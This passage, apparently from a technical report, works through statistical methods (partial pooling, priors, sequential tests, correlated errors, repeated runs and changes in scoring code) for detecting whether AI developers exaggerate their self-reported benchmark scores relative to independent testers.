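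They then used a hierarchical model to separate the error shared by all polls of an election from the error that differed between polls. The shared error averaged 2.1 points in absolute size in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. Averaging more polls of the same race does not reduce it. Across all the elections, the shared errors roughly cancelled between the two parties, so a simple average over the whole collection would not have revealed them.

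The shared part probably arises because pollsters miss the same kinds of people and use similar methods to predict who will vote. Independent testers of AI models also use similar software and reach open models through the same hosting companies. The factor of two is not a general rule, as Andrew Gelman, one of the authors, agreed in the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on his blog. Another commenter there described a newer study of 6,375 Senate polls, which found that errors had become smaller but more uniform. Smaller errors make poll averages more accurate, but averaging removes only the errors that differ between polls, so it helps less when errors are uniform.

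### Partial pooling and the shrinkage formula

Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating each developer's average gap from its own releases alone and giving every developer the industry average. The data and the prior together determine how close the estimates are to the industry average.

The hierarchical model assumes that developers are exchangeable. This means that, before seeing the gaps, the analyst knows nothing that would make one developer more likely than another to have a large bias, so swapping their names would not change the prior. The model can then treat their true average gaps as draws from one distribution, with mean b and standard deviation η. The assumption is doubtful if some developers publish all their settings and others publish none. In that case, the analyst can give the two groups separate means, so that developers need to be exchangeable only within their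 group.

Let θ be a developer's true average gap and ḡ the average of its k measured gaps. If a single gap varies around θ with variance s² + tau², then ḡ has variance V = (s² + tau²)/k. With normal distributions, the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

−(ḡ − θ)²/2V − (θ − b)²/2η²

The first term penalises values of θ far from the developer's own results, and the second penalises values far from the industry average. At the maximum the slope is zero, so (ḡ − θ)/V = (θ − b)/η². Solving for θ gives

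θ̂ = b + B(ḡ − b), with B = η²/(η² + V)

The estimate moves from the industry average towards the developer's own average by the fraction B. The curvature at the maximum gives the posterior variance, 1/(1/V + 1/η²). The estimate is again an inverse-variance average, with the industry average as one extra measurement whose standard error is η.

Suppose a developer's gaps average +4 points over four releases. Each gap has a standard deviation of 3, which combines a chance error of 2.7 and a tau of 1.3. The industry average is 1 and η is 1.5. Then V = 9/4 = 2.25 and η² = 2.25, so B is one half. The estimate is 2.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.06. The developer's data alone would give an estimate of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

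With a single release at +4, the estimate would be 1.6, and with 16 releases averaging +4 it would be 3.4. The estimate for a company with a long record therefore depends mostly on that record. In practice the industry average is uncertain too. If it were estimated from ten such developers, the standard deviation would rise from 1.06 to 1.11.

The measured gaps in Epoch's eight rows run from −2.7 to +2.8 points. If the true gaps have a spread of 1 point, the formula shrinks this range to between +0.3 and +0.9. One noisy measurement per company is hardly enough to tell the companies apart.

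### Honest developers with biased peers

A developer that reports honestly could fairly object to pooling data across developers, because the model raises its estimated bias when its competitors exaggerate. Pooling also benefits a developer that exaggerates more than the rest, since its competitors' more honest reports lower its estimate.

Pooling can make an honest developer look biased and an exaggerating developer look less biased. In the example above, an honest developer with a true average gap of zero would get an estimate of 0.5 on average, and a developer that exaggerates by 8 points would get 4.5. But pooling also makes the honest developer's estimate more accurate. An estimate from its own four releases is right on average but typically misses by 1.5 points, whereas the pooled estimate typically misses by 0.9, including the half-point of bias that pooling adds. For the 8-point developer,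 pooling raises the typical error from 1.5 to 3.6.

In this example, pooling improves the estimate for any developer whose true average gap is within 2.6 points of the industry average. That covers 92% of developers if the true gaps follow the normal distribution the model assumes. The objection is strongest for the other 8%, which include the companies an investigator most wants to find.

The normal distribution is part of the problem because it makes extreme developers very improbable. *A Bias‐Corrected Bayesian Nonparametric Model for Combining Studies With Varying Quality* (2025) offers an alternative for medical studies, which treats each study as either biased or unbiased and adds a bias term only for the biased ones. Suppose 80% of AI developers have an average gap of exactly zero, and the gaps of the other 20% have a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 2. The industry average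 is still 1 point.

| Developer's average over four releases | Estimate with one normal distribution | Estimate with two groups | Probability of belonging to the biased group |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5% |
| +4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 83% |
| +8 | 4.5 | 6.9 | Over 99% |

The two-group model finds little evidence of bias for the first developer and no longer understates the evidence for the third. However, the analyst must supply or estimate the proportion of developers that are biased, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. If 20% of ten developers are biased, the biased group contains only two companies.

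### The spread between ten developers

The example treated η as known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate it, and ten developers provide little information. Suppose that ten developers each have four releases, as above, and that their averages have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Chance and release deviations alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.5. Because variances add, the best estimate of η is also about 1.5, but its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 3.6. The developer that averages +4 would get an estimate of 1.0 if η were at the lower end of that interval and about 3.6 if it were at the upper end.

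The prior on η therefore has a large influence. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. For each of three priors, the table gives the estimate for the +4 developer, averaged over the possible values of η.

| Prior on η | Estimate with ten developers |
|---|---|
| Half-normal with scale 0.5, which expects developers to be much alike | 1.4 |
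| Half-normal with scale 2 | 2.3 |
| All values from 0 to 10 equally likely | 2.5 |

With forty developers and the same scatter, the first two estimates would be 1.9 and 2.4, so the difference would shrink but not disappear. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues got similar results with several priors, but they had data from 608 elections. They preferred the half-normal distribution to the traditional inverse-gamma because the inverse-gamma rules out values near zero. Applied to AI developers, an inverse-gamma prior would rule out in advance that all companies report about equally well.

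Even with a reasonable prior, a model can estimate a positive spread when the true spread is zero. When Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted their model to polls simulated without any shared error, it estimated a shared error of about 0.2 points. An estimated η of a few tenths of a point is therefore poor evidence that developers differ.

Analysts have to state their priors openly, so others can criticise them. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing AI tests, makes this point in reply to the complaint that priors are subjective. It also recommends simulating data from the prior before fitting the model, to check whether the prior implies anything absurd. With ten developers, it would be wise to publish the results under several priors as well.

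### Priors from medical trials

Medical researchers can also choose priors by learning from earlier collections of studies how large biases usually are. Welton and colleagues proposed a model for this in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors* (2009). It assumes that a trial with a flaw, such as letting doctors know which patients get the drug, measures the true effect plus a bias. The biases of trials on the same medical question vary around an average for that question, and those averages vary around an overall average. These three levels correspond to the release deviation, the developer effect and the industry average.

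The largest early application was the BRANDO study, published as *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates* (2012). It covered 1,973 trials in 234 meta-analyses and compared trials with and without each flaw within the same meta-analysis, which didn't require knowing a treatment's true effect. On average, trials exaggerated the benefit by 13% when double-blinding was absent or unclear, 11% when randomisation was inadequate or unclear, and 7% when staff might have foreseen which treatment the next patient would get.

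Most of the exaggeration came from outcomes that depend on someone's judgement, and there was little evidence of it for deaths and other objective outcomes. A similar difference is plausible between AI tests with fixed answers and those graded by a person or another model. Researchers could check this with a hierarchical model that gives the two kinds of test separate averages.

Rhodes, Mawdsley and colleagues (2017), in *Label‐invariant models for the analysis of meta‐epidemiological data*, criticise Welton's model for forcing flawed trials to vary at least as much as sound ones, which it does by adding a random bias to each flawed trial. Their alternative multiplies the variance by a factor that can be above or below 1. In 2,091 trials, the true effects varied 88% more among trials with fewer than 100 participants than among larger ones. They varied an estimated 23% less among trials with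 inadequate or unclear concealment of the next treatment, though the interval was very wide. An AI developer that exaggerates could also have very regular gaps, for example if it added 2 points to every score.

Welton and colleagues also show that a study at high risk of bias can add only limited information, however large it is. The same is true of a developer's own score. In the shrinkage example, someone who knows only the score that an unfamiliar developer reports could subtract the industry average of 1 point, but an uncertainty of about 2 points would remain even if the developer had run the test a thousand times.

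Experts can supply the prior where no suitable collection exists. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) used this approach for eight studies of a treatment in pregnancy. The adjustment moved the combined estimate by only about 10% but almost tripled its variance. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (2019) instead took its priors from 64 earlier meta-analyses with 866 trials. AI testing has no equivalent collection yet. SPAR's 194 pairs are the nearest candidate, but their gaps vary so much that a prior based on them would be far too wide for a test like GPQA Diamond.

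### Posterior probabilities and false positives

A natural rule is to signal bias when there is more than a 95% posterior probability that a developer's average gap exceeds the tolerance. This threshold does not give the rule a 5% false-positive rate. The table applies the rule once, after four releases, with the standard deviations from the earlier example and a tolerance of half a point.

| Industry average in the model | Chance of flagging an honest developer | Chance of flagging a developer with a 4-point bias |
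|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1 | 1% | 63% |
| 3 | 16% | 95% |
| No pooling | 2% | 75% |

With pooling, an honest developer's risk of a false alarm depends on how biased its competitors are, and in a badly biased industry it is three times the conventional 5%. In an honest industry, the rule detects the developer that exaggerates by 4 points only about half as often as it would without pooling.

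Checking the results after every release adds to the problem. If the prior treats all values of the bias as equally likely, the posterior probability that the bias is above zero equals one minus the one-sided p-value. Even if a developer has no bias, an analyst who checks this probability after each of ten releases has about a 17% chance of seeing it pass 95% at least once.

Bayesians reply that the false-positive rate is the wrong standard. It gives the probability of an alarm if the developer is honest, whereas a reader of the alarm wants to know how likely the developer is to be biased. If the prior matches the real distribution of developers, at least 95% of those the rule flags will have a bias above the tolerance. This holds no matter when the analyst stops, because the posterior accounts for every result that influenced the decision to stop.

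Hierarchical models also address the problem of monitoring many developers. Luettgau and colleagues hold that these models need no correction for multiple comparisons because they estimate everything together. Suppose ten developers each have a true gap of 1 point and an average with a standard error of 1.5. The highest of the ten averages will be about 3.3 by chance. If the model estimates that developers differ little, with η at 0.5, it pulls that figure back to 1.2.

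This reply holds only if the prior is right, and ten developers are too few to confirm that. It also concerns accuracy across developers as a group, so the estimate for an honest company in the third row of the table could still be wrong.

An analyst can get some of both guarantees by simulating thousands of honest developers, applying the rule after every release, and raising the threshold until no more than 5% of them are ever flagged. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate the size of each bias with the hierarchical model and use e-values to decide when to raise an alarm. Other designers of statistical tools for AI testing are also divided between conventional and Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) chooses conventional statistics for its software, but concedes that one of its own recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian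 methods.

### A bias that drifts

So far we have treated the developer effect as constant over time. Jackman made the same assumption about house effects, and asked all five polling companies to confirm that they had not changed their procedures during the campaign. The assumption is reasonable over four months, but an AI developer may change its testing staff, software and habits over several years.

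A simple remedy is to let the developer's average gap move by a small random step at each release. Let γ be the standard deviation of the step and C the variance of the current estimate. Before the next release, the uncertainty grows to P = C + γ². The new gap then gets the weight

K = P/(P + s²)

The old estimate has weight 1 − K, and the new variance is (1 − K)P. Engineers use this procedure, the Kalman filter, to track moving objects with noisy instruments. After several releases, K settles at a constant value. The latest release then has weight K, the one before it K(1 − K), the one before that K(1 − K)², and so on. The table shows the result for s = 2.7, with tau at zero and no information from other developers.

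| Typical step per release, γ | Weight of latest release | Weight of fifth most recent | Weight of tenth most recent | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 17% | 8% | 3% | 1.1 |
| 1 point | 31% | 7% | 1% | 1.5 |
| 2 points | 52% | 3% | 0.1% | 1.9 |

Without drift, the standard deviation would keep falling as releases accumulated, but drift keeps it above a floor. If the bias typically moves by 1 point per release, even a hundred releases determine its present value no more precisely than three or four releases from a developer whose bias never changes. The hundred releases are still quite informative about the developer's average bias over the whole period.

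A random walk has no tendency to return to its starting point, so after 16 steps of 1 point the bias would typically be 4 points from where it began. An analyst who finds this implausible can add a slight pull towards the industry average at every step, which also means the other developers' releases continue to inform the estimate. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used a straight-line trend within each campaign, and *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) modelled a single jump in one company's bias when it changed its method.

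Choosing γ raises a more severe version of the same difficulty as choosing η, because a few noisy releases from one company provide almost no information about how fast its bias changes. Drift in the tester effect, such as a gradual shrinking of CAISI's offset on SWE-bench Verified, would look the same as every developer's bias drifting at once.

### Hierarchical models in AI testing

*HiBayES* is the most developed hierarchical framework for AI tests, but it analyses a tester's own results and has no term for reporting bias. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, and placed overall performance midway between them. A plain average over all the answers would have been much closer to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions.

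Under the priors in that example, the two subjects would be expected to differ far less than they did, but the estimates stayed close to the raw percentages because there were thousands of answers to outweigh the priors. Ten developers are too few to outweigh a prior in this way.

In their framework, Luettgau and colleagues treat two AI models as equivalent if one's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. Applying this rule to reporting bias would be risky. A developer with only two checked releases would have a very wide interval, which could easily contain the narrow interval of an honest developer with a long record. The two would then count as equivalent, even though there is little data on the first.

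UK AISI states in a footnote to its *HiBayES* announcement that it makes "no claims about the integrity" of capabilities that developers report. The HiBayES software works from the detailed logs of Inspect, the institute's testing program, and outsiders rarely have such logs of a developer's tests.

Later work applies similar models to other biases. *Skewed Score* (2025) estimates whether an AI grader favours its own answers or longer ones, using only simulated data. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a multilevel regression to find what strengthens such favouritism on HealthBench, a medical test. Lin and Lin combine developers' reported scores into a single ranking, but they take the scores as given. They check whether the ranking holds when they exclude 38 benchmarks on which test methods conflicted.

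*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) is the closest in structure. It estimates the quality of a model's answers from users' ratings when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. One of its five models uses outside knowledge about response rates as a prior on the bias, but puts no informative prior on quality. An analyst of developers' scores could similarly put an informative prior on testers' offsets, but not on which companies exaggerate.

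SPAR's pairs would be an obvious first data set for such a model. SPAR plots each developer's mean gap with a separate 95% interval and does no pooling, so a ranking of those means will tend to put the developers with the fewest pairs at the top and bottom. Partial pooling would correct that. However, Artificial Analysis supplied many of the outside scores, and partial pooling could not separate that tester's offset from the industry average unless a second tester had also scored enough of the same models.

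## How many releases and how many years it takes

Partial pooling and the tests for bias need releases that an outsider has checked, and detecting a small bias takes many of them. The number depends on the size of the bias, the noise in each gap and the kind of test.

### A single planned test

Suppose an analyst decides in advance to collect n gaps, average them and test the average once. The average has a standard error of s/√n. With a tolerance of zero and a one-sided false-positive rate of 5%, the test signals bias when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For 80% power, the true bias must lie another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold, because chance pushes an average down by more than 0.842 standard errors only 20% of the time. So

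b = (1.645 + 0.842) s/√n

and solving for n gives

n = 6.18 (s/b)²

Miller derives a formula of the same form for the number of questions a benchmark needs. In both formulas, halving the effect quadruples the number needed. If the true gaps vary from release to release, s² becomes s² + tau², and with a tolerance of c points, b becomes b − c.

| Average bias | Releases needed, s = 2.7 | With tau = 3 | With tau = 0 and a half-point tolerance |
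|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 points | 12 | 26 | 21 |
| 1 point | 46 | 101 | 181 |
| 0.5 points | 181 | 403 | Never |

The tolerance greatly increases the number of releases needed when the bias is small. A 1-point bias exceeds a half-point tolerance by only half a point, so it is as hard to detect as a half-point bias with no tolerance. Raising the power to 90% also increases the number of releases needed to detect a 1-point bias from 46 to 63.

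An analyst with fewer releases may find nothing for lack of data. Lee (2026) discusses this problem in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, for studies in which people choose between two models' answers. If 56% of the first 50 judgments favour one model, the study needs about 731 judgments for 90% power. If it stops at 500 without a significant result, that is not evidence that the models are equally good, and Lee recommends describing the study as underpowered. An analyst with 12 gaps could likewise state that the test had 80% power to detect only biases of 1.9 points or more.

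### Tests that can stop early

Wald's sequential test usually needs fewer releases, because it can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The average number of releases it needs equals the average total evidence when it stops divided by the average evidence from each release. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, uses this relation in its own derivation.

With a false-positive rate of 5% and 80% power, the boundaries for the running total L are 2.77 and −1.56. If the bias is 1 point, the test ends at the upper boundary 80% of the time and at the lower one 20% of the time, so L averages 1.91 at the end. Each release adds b²/2s², or 0.069, on average, so the test takes an average of about 28 releases (1.91 / 0.069). If there is no bias, L averages −1.34 at the end and each release subtracts 0.069 on average, so the test takes an average of about 20 releases. *The relative efficiency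 of sequential tests* (2026) notes that, among tests with the same error rates, Wald's test needs the fewest releases on average in both cases.

These figures are a little too low because they assume that L stops exactly on a boundary, but the last release carries it past. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) identifies this overshoot as the source of the inaccuracy. In the examples in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026), the true averages were 2.2% to 13.8% above Wald's figure. The excess is larger here because a single release typically moves L by 0.37. A standard correction raises the averages to about 32 releases with a 1-point bias and 23 without one. The overshoot also means that the test makes slightly fewer errors than planned.

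The average also doesn't show how long some tests last. With a 1-point bias, about a fifth of tests last longer than the 46 releases of the planned test, and one in ten lasts longer than about 60. Tests can also be long when the true bias is between the two claims. If it is half a point, releases add nothing to L on average, so L moves up and down by chance until it reaches a boundary. This takes about 39 releases on average, and a little more than a third of these tests conclude that there is bias.

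An analyst can prevent very long runs by setting a maximum number of releases and forcing a decision when the test reaches it. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test for the detection of a single electron spin* describes this truncated test for a physics experiment with a limited number of samples. Forcing a decision changes the error rates, so the analyst has to calculate them for the truncated test.

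An open-ended e-value test with a threshold of 20 takes about 44 releases on average to detect a 1-point bias if the analyst bets on that size. The test will eventually detect the bias if it persists, but the wait varies widely. Half of the tests finish within about 35 releases, while one in ten needs about 90 or more. A little under two thirds of the tests have detected the bias after 46 releases, and it takes about 67 releases to match the planned test's 80%.

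The wait is longer when the size of the bias is unknown. If the analyst splits the stake equally between bets on 1, 2 and 5 points, the share on the 1-point bet has to grow about 60-fold before the total reaches 20. The average wait then rises from 44 releases to about 60.

### From releases to years

The 11 developers that Baack and colleagues studied made 139 releases in 2025, an average of between 12 and 13 each. At that rate, outsiders who checked every release would need nearly four years to check 46 from one developer. If they checked four a year, they would need eleven and a half years. However, 27 of the 139 announcements highlighted no benchmark, and some developers release far more often than others.

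Developers were releasing models faster by late 2026. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, counts eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of the year and 22 September. At those rates, Anthropic would take about four years to release 46 flagships, and OpenAI between five and six. The ten main Chinese developers released at least 28 flagships in the same period, a little under four a year each, so a typical developer in that group would need about twelve years.

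Anthropic released a model every 46 days in the first half of the year and every 26 days in the second. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis, and at that pace it would make 46 releases in about a year and a half. But faster releases won't shorten the wait if independent testers still check only four a year from each company.

Most users will have changed models long before the test is complete. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports data from Vercel, a web application host, that put the half-life of an AI model in use at six weeks. A finding after four years would therefore be of little help in deciding whether to trust a score for a model someone is using now, unless the developer's habits had stayed the same.

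Pooling developers saves a lot of time. With eleven developers and four checked releases a year from each, an analyst collects 44 gaps a year and reaches 46 in just over a year. However, the result describes only the industry average. If one of the eleven exaggerates by 5 points and the others are accurate, the industry average is 0.45 points, and a pooled test would need about 219 releases, or five years, to detect it. A test of the exaggerating developer alone needs two releases. If the analyst divides the 5% false-positive rate by eleven to allow for testing every developer separately, it needs four, which takes one year.

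### Scores with an outside check

Many scores are published, but few can be compared with an independent score for the same model and benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into one database, as of June 2026. These results cover 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and for 98.2% of them only one party reported a score. Both the developer and an outsider reported scores for 180 combinations.

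If the 180 gaps vary as much as the 194 pairs in SPAR's collection, which have a standard deviation of about 11 points, they give 80% power only against an average bias of 2 points or more. They would be nearly enough to detect an average bias of half a point if their standard deviation were 2.7 points, but they come from many different benchmarks and may vary more than that. Several gaps can also come from the same model, so the 180 gaps represent fewer than 180 independent releases.

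Reuel and colleagues also report that scores from different organisations often disagree. They group scores for the same model, benchmark and metric (the scoring rule). They flag a group if its highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's scale, or 5 points for a percentage score. Of the 181 groups with scores from more than one organisation, 94 (51.9%) exceeded this limit.

The 181 groups are a small and unusual selection, limited to models and benchmarks with scores from several organisations on a common metric, so the 51.9% doesn't mean that half of published scores are unreliable. Among all of the about 900 combinations with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% showed such a difference, presumably because most had no two scores on the same metric to compare. The 51.9% also includes differences between two outsiders, so it is not a comparison of developers with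 independent testers.

Some of the disagreements may come from the database itself. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2. That name covers models of several sizes, so the two organisations probably tested different ones. The software that matches names across sources was right for 98.3% of model names but only 77.4% of benchmark names in a check of 200 of each.

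The 5% limit also ignores sampling error, as noted in a table in the paper. With s at 2.7, two honest scores for the same model differ by more than 5 points about 6% of the time. With scores from three organisations, the highest and lowest differ by that much about 15% of the time, because the spread tends to grow with the number of scores. On a test with few questions, where a single run might have a standard deviation of 4 points, two honest single runs would exceed the limit 38% of the time. A developer that added 1 point to every score would rarely cross the limit as a result. The 51.9% is a good reason to look into differences in method but poor evidence about reporting bias in either direction.

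### Correlated releases

The required numbers assume that the gaps have independent errors, but real gaps share some of their error. A tester may use the same questions and software for every release, so a fault in how the software reads answers affects all the gaps in the same way. Releases close together in time are especially likely to share errors. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models in one week of September 2026, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. A tester that ran all four that week with a faulty version of its software would get four gaps with similar errors.

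Models can also resemble one another. 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，"AI减速"又成空话* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Flash versions 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 came out roughly three weeks apart. Models released this close together may well share a base model, a trained network that a developer turns into several products. If one of them does unusually well with the developer's own instructions, the next one probably will too.

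If every pair of gaps has the same correlation, ρ, the variance of the average of n gaps is

s²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

*The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) calls the factor in square brackets the classical design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of releases, which is the number of independent releases that would carry as much information:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As the number of releases n grows, the effective number of independent releases approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between releases. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand releases provide less information than ten independent ones.

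| Correlation | Effective number from 46 releases | Effective number from 181 releases | Limit | Smallest bias within reach, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 181 | None | Any |
| 0.01 | 32 | 65 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The last column gives the smallest bias that a planned test could detect with 80% power, however many releases the analyst collected. Even a very small correlation makes a 1-point bias harder to detect. A correlation of 0.01 raises the number of releases needed from 46 to 82. At 0.02 the test needs about 450, and above 0.022 no number of releases is enough.

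With s at 2.7, a correlation of 0.1 means that all the gaps share an error with a typical size of 0.85 points, which is not a pessimistic guess. CAISI's GPQA Diamond scores for two models averaged 1.65 points above Epoch AI's. Chance may explain part of that difference, but a shared error of 0.85 points in one tester's results would not be surprising.

An analyst who ignores the correlation will also get too many false alarms. With 46 releases and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the average is 0.93 points, but the usual formula gives 0.40. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% then signals bias in an honest developer 24% of the time.

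Using more than one tester lowers the smallest detectable bias. If two testers each check half of the releases, and the errors one repeats across releases are unrelated to the other's, the limit doubles to 20 effective releases and the smallest detectable bias falls from 2.1 points to 1.5. A single tester could not achieve this by checking more releases. The gain is smaller if both testers use the same software or hosting companies.

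The limit applies only when the correlation is equally strong between distant releases, as it is with a tester's permanent offset. The similarity between models probably fades as more releases separate them. *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (2020) calculates the effective number for people whose similarity depends on how far apart they live, and the same method can be used with time in place of distance. If neighbouring releases have a correlation of 0.3, releases two steps apart 0.09, and so on, the effective number is about 54% of the actual one, however many releases there are. Detecting a 1-point bias then takes about 84 releases instead of 46, which is slow but possible.

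The effective number of observations also depends on the question. *The Exceedance Design Effect* gives an example in which 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. For AI releases, a tester's permanent offset affects the industry's average but not a comparison between two developers, so the same 46 gaps can count as fewer than ten independent observations for the average and nearly 46 for the comparison.

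### Extra benchmarks and short-lived biases

Developers usually report several benchmarks with each release, so an analyst could collect more gaps from the same releases. The benefit is limited because whatever is peculiar to a release can affect all its scores. Suppose that gaps on different benchmarks for the same model have a correlation of 0.3 and that each has an s of 2.7. Five benchmarks then give as much information as 2.3 independent gaps, and ten give as much as 2.7. The number of releases needed for a 1-point bias falls from 46 to 20 with five benchmarks and to 17 with ten. The first few extra benchmarks are therefore worthwhile, but the rest add little. An extra benchmark can even make the estimate worse if the set-up affects its scores much more than it affects scores on the original benchmark.

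Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured a similar correlation. They ran each of 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. A model that solved a problem once usually solved it again, and the median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74. A model's 495 runs were therefore only about as informative as 125 independent runs for estimating how well it would do on new problems.

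A bias may also end before an analyst has enough releases to detect it. If a developer exaggerates for only ten releases, the limit is again about 2.1 points, because the analyst can never have more than ten independent gaps as evidence. A planned test would detect a 1-point bias over those ten releases only 32% of the time, even if the analyst knew exactly when the bias began and ended. At the average pace of 2025, ten releases take less than ten months.

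### More runs instead of more releases

Because the required number depends on s², better measurement can save years. If the developer and the tester use identical questions and settings, only run-to-run noise remains. With σ as the standard deviation of one complete run, and K₁ and K₂ as the two parties' numbers of runs,

s² = σ²(1/K₁ + 1/K₂)

For GPQA Diamond, σ is about 1.8 points. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), a paper on how language models reason, reports a standard deviation below 2 points over eight runs, which supports a figure of that size. The table gives the number of releases needed to detect a 1-point bias.

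| Developer's runs | Tester's runs | s | Releases needed, tau = 0 | Releases needed, tau = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 41 | 47 |
| 1 | 16 | 1.9 | 22 | 28 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.9 | 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.6 | 3 | 9 |

If the developer runs the test only once, the noise from that run remains in the gap, and the tester can't reduce it. Even with unlimited runs, the tester would still need 21 releases. Five runs by the developer would lower that number much more than another hundred by the tester.

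Run-to-run noise varies greatly between tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, gives results from three runs of each benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point, and the large benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.2 points or less, but one test's standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. Agent tests can be far noisier. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same 95 tasks 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, partly because the AI grader writes new marking criteria on each run.

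On a test that noisy, detecting a 1-point bias would take 361 releases if each party ran the test once per release, but only 23 if each ran it 16 times. Repeating runs therefore helps most on agent tests, although each run also costs more.

When both parties use the same fixed set of problems, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, which seems to suggest that repeated runs are hardly worth the money, but that figure is for predicting performance on new problems.

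Wang found that repeated runs help a lot when comparing two models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference typically has to reach 11 points to be significant if the analyst ignores that both models answered the same questions. Matching the answers question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

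More runs can't remove real differences between releases. With tau at 3, detecting a 1-point bias takes 101 releases when s is 2.7, and would still take 56 if measurement were perfect. More runs don't remove a tester's permanent offset either. If that offset is typically 0.85 points, a bias below 2.1 points can't be reliably detected even with no other noise. Using identical settings helps more, because it removes many of the differences in method that cause the offset.

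Different settings also limit how much repeated runs within a single release can help, because they leave some error from the choice of questions. In Miller's example with two different models and 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

Outsiders seldom know enough to copy a developer's settings. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result included the temperature and maximum output length. For the 180 combinations with scores from both sides, the developers' entries contained none of this information, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of it on average. If a developer averages five runs, as Anthropic normally does, publishing the complete settings could let a tester with 16 runs detect a 1-point bias after six releases instead of 46. At four checked releases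 a year, that is 1.5 years instead of 11.5.

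## When test methods change between releases

Even the shortest of these waits, a year and a half for one developer, is long enough for test methods to change. Tests become too easy for newer models, testers rewrite their software, and developers give their models better tools and more time. Any of these changes can shift a gap by more than the 1-point bias that an analyst is looking for.

### Changes on one side and on both

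Suppose a method change adds d points to the developer's score and t points to the independent tester's. On a test of ability, the gap then moves by

d − t

If a change in test method shifts the developer's score by d and the tester's score by t, the gap between them (developer minus tester) shifts by d − t. When both parties adopt the change and it affects their scores equally, the new gaps are comparable with the old ones. When only the developer adopts it, the gap shifts by d, which looks like reporting bias. When only the tester adopts it, the gap shifts by −t, so an improvement in the tester's software can make every developer's reporting look more honest.

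A new version of a test is usually harmless if the developer and the tester both switch to it. The AIME mathematics competition has new problems every year, but if both move from the 2025 problems to the 2026 ones, their results still come from the same questions. The danger is that they use different versions under one name. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, has dated versions, but some announcements omit the date, so Baack and colleagues had to infer the version from the model's release date and the footnotes.

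Even a shared change can affect the size of the gap. If a harder version lowers scores from 95% to 60%, the chance error in a score more than doubles for the same number of questions. If a developer publishes the best of five runs, its gap would then also more than double, even though it still selects scores the same way.

New scoring can do more damage, as Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, shows with VLA-Arena, a public ranking of models that control robots. The ranking includes a safety cost, and a lower cost is better. The old scoring code wrongly counted some objects as fallen before the robot had moved, and added the penalty only when the robot completed its task, so the more successful models paid more. A revision labelled "non-breaking" replaced the code. Jiang applied both versions to the same recorded runs of two models:

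| Model | Safety cost, old code | Safety cost, new code |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA | 3.9 | 15.3 |

The order reverses even though the robots' behavior did not change. If the developers had used the old code and an outsider had used the new code, SmolVLA's developer would seem to have understated the danger by 11.4 units and π0's developer would seem to have overstated it by 5.3, even if both were honest. Of the 30 entries in the ranking, 26 have numbers compatible with the old code.

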